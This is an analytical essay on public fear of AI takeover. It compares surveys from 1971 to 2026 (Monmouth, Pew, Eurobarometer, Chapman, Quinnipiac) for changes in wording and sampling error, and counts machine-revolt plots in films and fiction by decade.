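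At the University of Illinois, the psychologist Morton Wagman gave 121 students a questionnaire of 100 statements about computers. In *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer* (Wagman, 1983), he interpreted two groups of answers as a concern that intelligent computers might eventually control society, or at least make human thought less special. The statements in those groups hardly support the claim about control. They include "The more we use computers the more we will devalue people's worth" and two that compare computers with counsellors, but none about machines in charge. On the ten statements about society, the students' average score was slightly favourable to computers (35.6, where 40 would be neutral and higher scores are more hostile). They were most hostile to computers as counsellors.

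Reese and colleagues interviewed 1,076 Texans by telephone between February and May 1984. Their question about threats was again about a human institution using a powerful tool. They asked whether respondents agreed that the government would be able to use new communication technology to invade people's privacy, and 52% did.

### Comparing "computers" with "AI"

These surveys show that many people were uneasy about computers long before they had an opinion on AI. There is much weaker evidence that people already feared a takeover. It consists mainly of the Canadian 28%, most of whom were probably not imagining a revolt of machines. Sherman's comparison of 2015 with the 1950s remains untested, because even Lee's survey came too late to test it.

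The Canadian figure of 28% can't be compared directly with the British poll of March 2016, in which 36% feared that AI would destroy humanity. The two questions differ in country, in the machine named and in what it is supposed to do, so the eight-point gap doesn't show that fear rose over those 45 years. These differences may also skew the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody can say which effect is larger. Having one's personal life taken over is a milder fate than extinction, so more people should be willing to predict it, which would make the Canadian figure too high for the comparison. But "computer" in 1971 meant an existing machine that most people thought incapable of human thought, while "AI" invites people to imagine a future one that can think, which would make the Canadian figure too low.

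Three of the Canadian statements could still be useful if a pollster put them to Canadians again in the same words: that computers will take over our personal lives, that they can think the way humans can, and that they can make some important decisions better than people. Only the first concerns fear, but the other two would help show whether that fear had become one of intelligent machines. Repeating questions can reveal large changes. La Porte and Metlay found that the share of Californians who thought the atomic bomb had made life better fell from 49% to 26% in two years.

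The same wording can change meaning over several decades. In 1971 most Canadians knew computers as machines that printed their bills. By 2015 many carried one everywhere and used it all day, so someone who agreed that computers would take over our personal lives might simply have been expressing frustration with their phone.

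## What surveys show from 1987 to 2026

In 1987 the American polling company Cambridge Reports asked people whether computers with artificial intelligence, if computer scientists were able to develop them, would do society more good than harm, more harm than good, or about equal amounts of each. Monmouth University put the same question to 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, less than three months after the open letter on AI research, and to another 805 in January 2023. The table shows the answers in per cent.

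| | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 39 | 42 | 41 |
| About equal amounts | 29 | 43 | 46 |
| More good than harm | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| None of these answers | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| "More harm" among those who chose an answer | 44 | 44 | 43 |

The proportion of Americans expecting more harm than good from AI hardly changed in 36 years. Among people who chose one of the three answers, it was the same in the spring of 2015 as in 1987, even after a year of famous warnings.

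People may have been less pessimistic between the two polls. 1987 was near the peak of an earlier wave of interest in AI, just before coverage in *The New York Times* began to fall, so it wasn't a quiet year to use as a baseline. Pessimism could have faded in the 1990s and returned in 2014 without changing the results of either poll. The polls count against general pessimism about AI having reached a new high in 2015, but not against it having returned.

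Optimism did fall between 1987 and 2015, and the number of pessimists for every optimist rose from about two to nearly four. Monmouth called the 2015 result slightly more pessimistic than a generation before, which is fair as a description of that ratio. But the share choosing the middle answer grew far more than the share choosing the pessimistic one. People may have stopped expecting AI to do much good because it had disappointed them for decades, not because they feared it. The question also covers every kind of harm, so someone worried only about jobs would give the same answer as someone expecting extinction.

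### Which changes exceed sampling error

Chance alone could produce a difference between two polls as large as the square root of the sum of their squared margins of error.

Monmouth's published margins of error for 2015 and 2023 aren't directly comparable, because only the 2023 margin accounts for weighting. Pollsters weight some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population, which makes the results less precise. Without weighting, the margin for the 805 people polled in 2023 would be about 3.5 points. The published margin is 5.7 points, about 1.65 times as large. Applying the same factor to 2015 raises that year's margin from 3.1 to 5.1 points. Monmouth gives no sample size for 1987, so the 1987 margin in the table below is based on an assumed sample of 1,000 people and the same factor. The margins are smaller for percentages far from 50.

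| Change | Size in points | Largest change that chance would usually produce |
|---|---|---|
| More harm, 1987 to 2015 | +3 | 7 |
| More good, 1987 to 2015 | −9 | 5 |
| Equal amounts, 1987 to 2015 | +14 | 7 |
| More harm, 2015 to 2023 | −1 | 8 |
| More good, 2015 to 2023 | −2 | 5 |
| Worried about human existence, 2015 to 2023 | +11 | 8 |
| Very worried about human existence, 2015 to 2023 | +9 | 6 |

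The fall in optimism after 1987 is therefore real, unless Cambridge Reports interviewed fewer than about 240 people, which would be very few for a national poll. The small movements in "more harm" could all be chance, but they could also hide a true change of several points in either direction, so "flat" here means that pessimism did not change much.

### Worry about human existence

The last two rows of the table come from a question much closer to takeover fear. Monmouth asked how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". In 2015, 16% were very worried and 28% were somewhat worried, for a total of 44%. By 2023 the total had risen to 55%, mostly because the share who were very worried had grown to 25%.

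Nobody had asked this question before 2015, so the results cannot show whether the warnings of 2014 raised the level of worry, which might have been 25% or 45% in 2013. Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, a short history of polling on AI, mentions a 2008 survey about jobs lost to automation and a 2011 survey in which 57% of Americans had heard at least a little about Watson, the IBM computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Neither included a question on whether people expected machines to get out of control.

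The rise between 2015 and 2023 is larger than chance would usually produce, but question order may have contributed to it. In 2023, Monmouth first asked about ChatGPT, AI-written news articles and students cheating. Then, immediately before the question on human existence, it asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way another regulates drugs. None of these questions was in the 2015 interview. People who have just considered whether AI needs a regulator may be readier to call it dangerous. The questions about overall harm, jobs and quality of life came before the new questions, and the answers to them did not change.

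The questions about ChatGPT, news articles and cheating are unlikely to explain the whole rise. Monmouth asked about self-driving delivery trucks next, and support for them rose from 29% to 35%. It should have fallen if the earlier questions had simply put people in a bad mood about AI. Opposition to military drones that choose which buildings to attack grew from 54% to 63%, so the change may mainly reflect concern about machines that could kill. Monmouth asked about a regulator after the trucks and drones, so these answers can't show whether that question had an effect.

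### Worry among people who had heard nothing

Monmouth's 2015 poll has no earlier results to compare with, but it does allow a rough comparison between people who had heard about recent developments in AI and people who hadn't. Only 12% had heard a lot, while 35% had heard nothing at all.

| Heard about recent developments | Worried about human existence | Expected more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
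| A lot | 44% | 33% |
| A little | 42% | 38% |
| Nothing | 47% | 51% |

People who followed the subject were no more worried than people who didn't. They should have been more worried if news of the warnings had caused most of the worry. More than a third of the worried Americans had heard nothing about recent developments, so they must have got the idea somewhere else or formed it on the spot when the interviewer described computers "being able to think for themselves". This suggests that much of the worry would have existed without Hawking and Musk.

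The comparison is rough. Only about 120 people had heard a lot, so a real difference of ten points or more could easily have gone unnoticed. Education also complicates the comparison, because graduates were more than twice as likely as people who had not gone beyond high school to have heard a lot about AI, and they were much less worried (28% against 54%). Hearing the warnings could therefore have increased graduates' worry without making them more worried than everyone else. Some people who remembered Musk's remark about demons might also not have counted it as a "development".

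However, the results by age in the two polls also show little sign that the people who heard most about AI became the most frightened. The share of adults under 35 who had heard a lot about AI rose from 12% in 2015 to 45% in 2023, by far the biggest increase of any age group, but the share who were worried rose only from 42% to 46%. Among people aged 55 and over, worry rose from 49% to 61%. These groups are small enough that chance could account for much of the difference between them.

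### Robots in Europe

The Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, repeated questions about robots before and after the alarm of the mid-2010s. *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, by Gnambs and Appel, compares the answers of 80,396 people in 27 countries in March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017. Its general score combines three questions about whether people viewed robots positively, whether robots were good for society because they help people, and whether robots were needed for hard or dangerous jobs. Other questions asked how comfortable people would feel with a robot doing particular things. All the averages below are on a scale from 0 to 9, where higher is more favourable.

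| | March 2012 | December 2014 | March 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General view of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| A robot assisting you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| A robot operating on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| A robot helping elderly or infirm people | not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

Gnambs and Appel found that Europeans' general view of robots worsened by 0.21 standard deviations between 2012 and 2017, and their comfort with robots at work fell by 0.30. A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. These changes mean that the average European in 2017 was less favourable to robots in general than about 58% of Europeans had been in 2012, and less comfortable with one at work than about 62% had been. The researchers point out that campaigns to change people's attitudes seldom produce larger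 shifts. Each survey included nearly 27,000 people, so sampling error is negligible.

The two declines differed in timing. The general view fell fairly steadily, by 0.19 points before December 2014 and 0.22 points after it, and the decline probably began before anyone had heard Hawking's warning. Comfort with robots at work barely moved until December 2014, then dropped by 0.83 points, about nine-tenths of its total fall. This is the only clear mid-decade change in any survey with readings from both before and after the alarm.

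People became less comfortable with robots as colleagues but slightly more comfortable with robots as surgeons and drivers. This does not look like fear of a takeover, since a robot out of control would be much more dangerous in an operating theatre than in an office. Gnambs and Appel suggest that news stories about robots taking jobs may have changed people's minds, though they could not test this. The surveys included no questions about whether robots might rebel or rule. Interviewers introduced a robot as a machine that helps people, such as a cleaner, a factory co-worker or a rescuer after a disaster, so someone who dreaded a superintelligence could still have rated such robots highly.

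### How wording changes the answer

Between 2015 and 2018, several pollsters each asked once about something like takeover fear. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts published and has since extended, includes a 2017 poll by Morning Consult and 2018 polls by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The table shows their results alongside those from Monmouth, Chapman University's yearly survey of fears, and the British poll taken in the month of the Go match.

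| Date | Pollster | Response counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Chapman | Afraid or very afraid of artificial intelligence | 22% |
| March–April 2015 | Monmouth | Worried that AI could threaten human existence | 44% |
| March 2016 | British poll | Fear that AI will destroy humanity | 36% |
| 2017 | Morning Consult | Agree that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat | 50% |
| 2018 | Brookings | AI is a threat to humans | 32% |
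| 2018 | GovAI | Highly capable AI would be extremely bad, possibly causing extinction | 12% |

No two of these pollsters asked the same question, so their figures can't be combined into a trend. Comparing them would suggest that fear more than doubled between April 2015 and 2017 and then collapsed by 2018, but both conclusions would be wrong, or at least unsupported.

The effect is clearest in the spring of 2015, when Chapman and Monmouth interviewed Americans within weeks of each other and Chapman got 22% while Monmouth got 44%. Monmouth's figure includes people who were only "somewhat worried", while Chapman's counts only those who were at least "afraid". Counting only Monmouth's "very worried" lowers its figure to 16%.

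Morning Consult's result is odd for a different reason. Calling AI humanity's *greatest* existential threat, ahead of nuclear war and everything else, is a much stronger claim than saying one is somewhat worried about it, yet more people agreed with it. The format probably explains this. People tend to agree with a statement that a survey presents to them, particularly when they have no settled opinion, though 31% still disagreed. The statement also resembles Musk's 2014 remark about "our biggest existential threat", so some respondents may have recognised it.

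GovAI's respondents had to choose among several outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad; 22% chose "on balance bad", and 18% said they did not know. Far fewer people choose catastrophe when they have to weigh it against milder possibilities.

In a second poll in 2018, Brookings asked how likely robots were to "take over most human activities" within 30 years, and 52% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely. As in the British poll, many of them may have been thinking of jobs.

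Numerical estimates are no steadier. AI Impacts lists two American polls from 2023 that asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In March, the median answer in a Public First poll was 1% for the next hundred years. In June, the median answer in a Rethink Priorities poll was 15% for the period up to 2100. Public First asked about a longer period, over which the chance of extinction can't be smaller, so at most one of these figures can describe what Americans believed, unless they changed their minds dramatically in three months. Public First offered six answers, of which 1% was the third lowest. Presumably, many people have never thought of a number and are influenced by the options offered.

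Even nearly identical questions can produce misleading trends. The US National Science Foundation asked eight times between 1983 and 2003 whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. In 2018 GovAI asked the same about "automation and AI". GovAI's *Trend across time* reports that the share of people who agreed had fallen by 12 points since 2003. This is not clear evidence of growing anxiety, because the share who disagreed was about the same and "don't know" had risen by 18 points. The earlier surveys were by telephone and GovAI's was online, where it may be easier to admit having no opinion. The researchers could not say how much of the change was in people's views.

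### The Chapman survey of fears

Chapman University asks Americans every year how afraid they are of dozens of things. *America's Top Fears 2015* (2015) gives results for 88 fears from a sample of 1,541 adults surveyed that April. Robots frightened 23.9% of them and artificial intelligence 22.2%, ranking 38th and 40th, below public speaking, insects and blizzards. More people were afraid of companies tracking their personal data (44.6%) than of either robots or AI.

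Nextgov's *Americans Are More Afraid of Robots Than Death* (2015) based its headline on a survey in which 23.9% of respondents feared robots and 21.9% feared dying. Fear of reptiles was more common than either. The two-point gap between robots and dying is within sampling error for a survey of that size.

Robots and AI no longer appear in the complete list of 79 fears that Chapman University (2016) published. A second measurement that year would have been very useful, because the interviews took place in April, just after the AlphaGo match. The closest thing to a continuous series is a question about losing jobs to machines, and its wording has changed twice.

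| Year | Wording | Afraid or very afraid |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Robots replacing workforce | 28.9% |
| 2016 | Computers replacing people in the workforce | 16.6% |
| 2017 | Computers replacing people in the workforce | 25.3% |
| 2018 | Computers replacing people in the workforce | 30.7% |
| 2024 | AI replacing people in the workforce | 46.8% |
| 2025 | AI replacing people in the workforce | 49.2% |

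The 2017 figure is from GlobalSpec, an engineering website, and the later ones are from Chapman University's *Complete List of Fears (2018)*, *The Complete List of Fears 2024* and *The Complete List of Fears 2025*.

The new wording may explain part of the drop in 2016, since "computers" sound tamer than "robots". But fear of cyberterrorism also fell by about a third that year, from 44.8% to 30.7%, and fear of corporate tracking fell by slightly more. The Americans Chapman surveyed in the spring of 2016 seem to have been less afraid of technology in general, even though, in the usual account, alarm about AI was then reaching its last high point.

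The rise after 2016 is just as hard to interpret, because nearly every fear on the list became more common. Chapman University's *America's Top Fears 2019* (2019) shows that 35.5% of Americans had the tenth most common fear in 2016, and 55.7% in 2019. Fear of computers replacing workers nearly doubled between 2016 and 2018, but fear of air pollution more than doubled over the same period, from 20.7% to 55.1%. Either Americans had become more anxious about almost everything, as Chapman concluded, or something about the survey had changed. Either way, the higher figure for computers does not show that people had changed their minds about computers in particular.

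The later growth is more specific. Fear of being unemployed was lower in 2024 (30.1%) than in 2018 (34.4%), while fear of machines replacing workers was 16 points higher, although the survey item had a new name. In 2026, specific fears about AI entered Chapman's top ten for the first time. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh. Both fears concern AI's effects on institutions, and someone could hold them while believing that AI would always follow human instructions.

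### Polls since ChatGPT

Pollsters asked about AI far more often after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and some began repeating the same questions. The clearest series is from the American Pew Research Center, which has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. According to AI Impacts, 37% were more concerned in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share rose to 52% in 2023, and TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports 52% again in 2026.

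That looks like a sudden jump of 14 points. Pew's samples are large (more than 10,000 people in 2021), so the jump almost certainly isn't due to chance. It came almost a decade after Hawking's article, and after millions of people had begun using a chatbot. But as with the Cambridge Reports question, "concerned" could mean concerned about anything.

Answers to other general questions have become more pessimistic recently. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. By September the figure was 53%, essentially unchanged. These figures don't show that pessimism rose from the 41% Monmouth found in 2023, because Monmouth offered "about equal amounts" as an answer, which nearly half the public chose, while Quinnipiac asked about people's own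 lives and reported no such middle option.

*Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) describes an October 2026 Pew survey of 5,273 adults. More people than before worried that AI was moving too fast. Pessimism increased most sharply about AI's effects on the environment and on schools, which are separate concerns from AI takeover. Young adults accounted for much of the rise.

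Polls now find widespread concern that AI could threaten human survival. In the September release of Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI systems could do so, including 38% who were very concerned. In a Politico poll the same month, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported this as terror, which overstates a belief that the chance is moderate.

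Compared with Monmouth's 44% in 2015 and 55% in 2023, Quinnipiac's 73% looks like the next point on a rising line. Both institutes used live telephone interviewers, which removes one common source of trouble. But Quinnipiac asked whether people were "concerned" that AI could "potentially" threaten survival, and both words make it easier to say yes. The polls on AI Impacts' list show how much difference such choices made within a few months of 2023:

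| 2023 | Pollster | Response counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Monmouth | Worried about a threat to human existence | 55% |
| April | YouGov | Concerned about AI causing human extinction | 46% |
| May | Reuters/Ipsos | Uncontrollable effects could risk humankind's future | 61% |
| July | AI Policy Institute/YouGov | At least somewhat concerned about a threat to human existence | 76% |

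The July figure is higher than Quinnipiac's in 2026. It is probably too high, because the AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution about AI, surveyed only voters, and offered four answers, three of which expressed concern. But results varied by 30 points within six months, so single polls cannot establish whether worry about survival grew between 2023 and 2026. The increase in strong concern is slightly better evidence. Monmouth found 16% very worried in 2015 and 25% in 2023, and Quinnipiac found 38% very concerned in 2026. A weaker question should add more lukewarm answers than strong ones, although it may add some of both.

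Some people who worry about human survival are not worried about an AI takeover. When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, and 33%, less than half the headline figure, chose autonomous AI agents doing harm themselves. The poll followed a summer of warnings about AI agents out of control. In the same month, according to Landymore, a researcher left the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives".

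Worry about AI can also be widespread but mild. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about bad effects of any kind from AI. Only 8% said a lot or nearly all the time, while 71% said only a little or not at all. People who give an opinion about extinction in a poll may rarely think about it otherwise.

### A peak, a step or the start of a rise

Fear of AI takeover did not peak in the mid-2010s. On the only repeated survey question about human existence, worry was 11 points higher in 2023 than in 2015, and nothing since suggests that it has fallen back to its 2015 level. If Sherman's "all-time high" of March 2015 was a record, worry has since exceeded it.

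The surveys can't show whether fear of AI takeover jumped around 2014, because the question about human existence hadn't been asked before then. Indirect evidence suggests there was no large jump. General pessimism was at the same level in 2015 as in 1987, people who had heard nothing about AI were as worried as people who followed it, and Europeans' general view of robots worsened at about the same pace before and after the warnings. This evidence doesn't rule out a rise of five or six points.

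It is still possible that 2015 was an early point in a continuing rise. The Monmouth figures fit that, but they also fit a level that stayed at about 44% until 2022 and then jumped. Concern in Pew's surveys was flat in 2021 and 2022 and 14 points higher in 2023, which makes a jump more likely than a slow climb, if worry about survival moved at the same time as general concern. If there was a jump, the public became markedly more worried after ChatGPT's release, about eight years after the famous warnings.

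The polls may have missed a small spike. Monmouth interviewed people during the alarm and then not again for nearly eight years. Worry could have been 38% in 2013, 44% in 2015 and 38% again in 2019 without any existing poll detecting the change.

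## How many films and stories about machine revolt were made, and when

Before the 1920s, stories in which machines rise against people were rare. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), citizens destroy their machines as a precaution after a philosopher argues that they might become conscious, enslave humanity and replace it, though the machines have done nothing alarming. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, points out that Jules Verne and H. G. Wells never gave their many imaginary devices any wishes of their own. In Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", from the 1890s, a chess-playing automaton strangles its maker in anger at losing, but it does not set out to harm anyone else.

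Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced both the word "robot" and the full-scale robot revolt. Its robots are artificial workers, grown rather than built, who kill almost everyone on Earth. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) connects these robots with slave labour and racial discrimination, so the play is partly about how people treat other people. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), an artificial brain builds 300-foot giants to conquer the world. The robot in the film *Metropolis* (1927) poses a different threat, since a rich man uses it to deceive his workers.

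By the early 1960s, machine revolt had faded as a theme in stories about computers. The mathematician Ascher (1962), in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, discussed nearly thirty works and concluded that machines dominating people "no longer seems to be a major theme". More of the stories were about human responsibility. In one, a small omission from a program throws a railway into confusion, and in another, people have relied on computers for so long that they have forgotten how to multiply. Ascher suggested that this was partly because she had left out robots, which are better equipped to revolt than a computer that can't move, and partly because many writers had adopted Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, from the early 1940s, which forbid a robot to harm a person. She thought the public might still be uneasy, and quoted a newspaper editorial that reassured readers that "one can always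 pull out the plug".

The mood in films may have been similar. Christopher Noessel, who blogs about technology in science fiction, judged whether films and television shows were positive or negative about AI. In *Untold AI* (2018), he reported that they started out very negative, have slowly become only slightly negative, and were most positive in the 1960s. But *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out near the end of that decade, and *Colossus: The Forbin Project* followed two years later.

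### What the machines do, and why

The table describes some of the best-known works since the first electronic computers.

| Year | Work | What the machines do | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | "With Folded Hands" | Stop people from doing anything risky | Their instructions are to guard people from harm |
| 1968 | *2001: A Space Odyssey* | A ship's computer kills most of the crew | To protect the mission |
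| 1970 | *Colossus: The Forbin Project* | American and Soviet defence computers join forces and rule the world | Their purpose is to prevent war |
| 1973 | *Westworld* | Robots in an amusement park kill visitors | They malfunction |
| 1979 | *Alien* | A ship's computer and an android let a creature kill the crew | Their owner wants the creature |
| 1984 | *The Terminator* | A military network tries to exterminate humanity | It becomes self-aware and treats people as a threat |
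| 1999 | *The Matrix* | Machines keep people in a simulated world | They use human bodies as a source of energy |
| 2004 | *I, Robot* | A central computer puts people under robot guard | To protect people from themselves |
| 2013 | *Her* | Virtual assistants form close relationships with people, then leave | They outgrow human company |
| 2015 | *Ex Machina* | An android kills her maker and abandons the man who helped her | To escape |
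| 2015 | *Avengers: Age of Ultron* | A peacekeeping program tries to wipe out humanity | It decides that people are the obstacle to peace |

*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) treats *The Terminator* as the model for most shows about AI going wrong. Yet in six of these eleven works, the machines pursue a purpose people gave them, in ways their makers did not foresee or did not admit to. These stories are closer to Wiener's bottle factory than to a slave revolt. *Alien* belongs to this group, but its machines have not taken over, since the company still controls them. Only six of the eleven are about the kind of takeover that matters for takeover fear: "With Folded Hands", *Colossus*, *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *I, Robot* and *Age of Ultron*.

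Many other fictional machines are friendly, such as C-3PO and R2-D2, the robots that help the heroes of *Star Wars*. Osawa and colleagues asked Japanese science-fiction experts to choose 115 fictional AIs, then scored each one's friendliness to humans from 0 to 1. Their averages for four types of AI give an overall score of about 0.73. The type that runs networks and buildings, which includes Skynet from *The Terminator*, averaged 0.82. The sample probably understates how common killer robots are, because the experts wanted variety and kept only the original when several AIs were alike. The University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* also found supporters, companions and equal partners among the AIs in films, books and games.

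The releases around the time of the alarm were just as mixed. *Transcendence* (2014) is about a scientist whose uploaded mind grows so powerful that his friends turn against him. *Big Hero 6* and *Interstellar*, from the same year, have helpful robots, and the hero of *Chappie* (2015) is a childlike police robot. *Terminator Genisys* (2015) returned to Skynet. On television, *Person of Interest* ran from 2011 to 2016 and had a superintelligence on each side. In *Untold AI video*, Noessel ranked it first among shows that stuck to the science, because it explored real research problems without the usual clichés.

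### Did films about AI become more common?

In *What AI Stories Aren’t We Telling (That We Should Be)?* (2018), Noessel also counted the films and shows about AI released each year. He found one or two early examples, more between 1970 and 1990, and then a slight lull. AI became a regular subject in 1999, and the number of releases rose steeply from 2011, three years before Hawking's article.

This count of titles could have grown just because the film industry did. Dividing by the number of all films made would correct for that, and Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* comes closest to doing so. It used a trained model to classify more than 24,000 film summaries on Wikipedia by whether the film had an AI character and whether that character was a friend or foe. The proportion of films with AI rose substantially in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, and has reached nearly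 15% in the 2020s. So the growth is not simply due to there being more films.

However, the share of these AIs that are villains has stayed at roughly half for seventy years. If both figures are right, about 7 or 8 in every 100 mainstream films of the 2020s have a villainous AI. Regular cinema-goers will have seen more evil machines than their counterparts in earlier decades, even though a film about AI is no more likely to have one than before.

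Stat Significant gives no error rate for the model. Wikipedia's editors may also write longer summaries of recent films, and a longer summary is more likely to mention a minor robot, a bias that dividing by the number of films doesn't correct. The villain figure for the 1950s must rest on few films, since AI characters were much rarer then. Villains also include characters who don't want to rule anybody, such as an android assassin, and might include a robot that obeys a criminal.

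Stat Significant attributes the recent increase to studios competing with streaming services by favoring films with spectacle and expensive effects. Superpowered robots suited such films, especially in the Marvel series. This explanation has little to do with fear. Franchises also inflate Noessel's count, which includes each *Terminator* film separately, as he acknowledged.

### What lists of films leave out

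Dividing by total output can't correct for films missing from the list. People compiling lists from memory tend to recall films they have seen recently, and users of film websites may label new releases more thoroughly than old ones. Noessel started with titles that eight people at a workshop could think of, then added films from Wikipedia and films tagged "AI" on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). This method probably finds nearly all the films from 2015 but a much smaller share of those from 1955, which would make any rise look steeper than it was.

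One remedy is to take the same number of works from every period. The Pudding's *who killed the world?* (2024) does this with the top 200 science-fiction films and shows of each decade since the 1950s. Such a sample can show whether a theme's share of popular science fiction grew, but not how many works were made. The Pudding's typical 1950s film is set in a world like the viewer's own, where the heroes use science to overcome a mysterious threat. That description fits an invasion from space at least as well as a machine revolt, so the B movies Sherman had in mind may be weak evidence of a fear of computers.

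Researchers often list AI films and stories for purposes that make the lists unsuitable for measuring how the number of such works grew. *Who makes AI?*, by Cave, Dihal and colleagues at Cambridge, examines the 142 most influential films featuring AI from 1920 to 2020 to find out how often AI scientists on screen are women. Older films have had longer to become influential, which may cancel out or even reverse the usual bias towards recent titles. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) uses science fiction to improve robots' behaviour. Its list of more than 650 works includes *Flowers for Algernon*, which has no intelligent machine and is about a man and a mouse whose intelligence is artificially increased.

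Osawa and colleagues' experts deliberately spread their choices over time, so their totals can't show growth either. The totals are also inconsistent, since the article's text gives 14 works before 1945, 64 from then to 1995, and 37 later, while its table gives 12, 74 and 29 for almost the same periods. The table is more useful for comparing the types of AI in each period. None of the 12 earliest AIs ran a network or other infrastructure, compared with 14 of the 74 in the middle period and 11 of the 29 most recent. Writers seem to have begun imagining a machine that is everywhere at once only after real computers and telephone networks made it plausible.

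Testing the claim that AI has replaced aliens as the great threat on screen requires a count of films about both. Quartz's 2018 essay *AIs have replaced aliens as our greatest world destroying fear* names films of each kind but doesn't count them. It traces the fear of sentient machines to *Blade Runner* (1982), although it also mentions *2001*, released fourteen years earlier. Its main example of the fear of aliens, *Alien*, also has a dangerous android. The *Avengers* films show why a few titles can't establish a trend. The heroes fought invading aliens in 2012, an AI in 2015 and another alien in 2018, so the first two films alone would suggest a shift from aliens to machines, but the third reversed it.

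### A count of takeover plots by decade

None of these counts separates takeover plots from other films about AI. For example, a table hosted by the University of Edinburgh lists *Age of Ultron* as a film with a helpful computer in a suit, which describes the hero's assistant but not Ultron. Sorting a published list film by film avoids this problem.

*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) lists 113 films found through IMDb keywords about robots and AI. The table below arranges them by release date. In a clear takeover plot, machines that people built try to rule, replace or destroy humanity or a whole society. The last column adds films that could reasonably be classified either as takeover plots or as something else.

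| Released | Films on the list | Clear takeover plots | With doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1930s and 1940s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1950s | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960s | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1970s | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 1980s | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| 1990s | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| 2000s | 28 | 6 | 10 |
| 2010s | 41 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 113 | 17 | 26 |

The clear cases are *Alphaville*, *Colossus*, *Screamers*, *I, Robot*, *9*, *Age of Ultron*, the six *Terminator* films, the three *Matrix* films and the two *Tron* films. The doubtful ones are *Star Trek: The Motion Picture*, *WarGames*, *WALL-E*, *Eagle Eye*, *Summer Wars*, the 2001 *Metropolis*, *Transcendence*, *Autómata* and *Alien: Covenant*. *WarGames* is doubtful because its computer nearly starts a nuclear war by mistaking it for a game. The *Transformers* films don't count because their robots come from another planet.

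Between 15% and 23% of the films are about a takeover, whereas Stat Significant found a machine villain in half of the films it covered. The two figures come from different sets of films, but the gap suggests that most machine villains on screen don't try to take over the world.

The number of AI films nearly tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, but the number with takeover plots did not grow as fast. Takeover films made up 21% of the list in the 2000s and 10% in the 2010s, or 36% and 17% if doubtful cases are included. There are so few films that the apparent fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that takeover plots became a larger share of AI films in the 2010s, the decade of the famous warnings about AI.

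Eleven of the seventeen clear cases belong to the *Terminator*, *Matrix* and *Tron* series. A sequel is evidence that an earlier film made money, but only weak evidence of a new worry. If we leave out the later films in those series, one or two new takeover stories appeared in every decade from the 1960s to the 2010s. The only one from the 2010s, *Age of Ultron*, was itself an *Avengers* sequel with a new kind of enemy.

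The list omits *The Invisible Boy* (1957), in which a supercomputer plans to rule the world, although Noessel's list includes it. Adding it would raise the takeover share for the 1950s from zero to a third. The list includes some films that hardly belong, such as *The Imitation Game*, which is about Alan Turing's wartime work. It leaves out television, novels and short stories, and it probably favours recent films because the researchers searched by keyword.

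Peiro and colleagues used software to group passages from the film synopses by vocabulary. They labelled the largest group, with 27% of the classified text, "antagonist". Its typical words include "gun", "door", "run" and "truck", and most of it comes from the *Terminator* films. The figure measures how much of the text describes chases and shooting, not the share of films in which AI is the enemy.

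Their list does support one of Noessel's findings, that film-makers did not lose interest when funding for AI research collapsed. Noessel dates the second of these "AI winters" to 1987–1993. The list has ten films from the seven years before it and nine from its seven years. Coverage of AI in *The New York Times* fell during the same period, so the number of films did not follow the amount of news coverage.

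Eight films came out in 2014, compared with three to five in every other year of the 2010s (counting *Ex Machina* by its cinema release in January 2015). A single year with eight could easily be chance. Still, someone who thought in early 2015 that there had been a lot of robot films lately would have been right, and might well have taken them for a response to Hawking and Musk.

### Could the films of 2014 and 2015 have responded to the warnings?

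A count of films by release year reflects decisions made several years earlier, because a writer has to finish the script, a studio has to approve and finance it, and the crew has to shoot and edit the film and often spend months adding visual effects. Filming dates show the latest that a studio could have committed to a story.

| Film | Filming began | Released |
|---|---|---|
| *Transcendence* | April 2013 | April 2014 |
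| *Ex Machina* | July 2013 | January 2015 |
| *Chappie* | October 2013 | March 2015 |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* | February 2014 | April 2015 |
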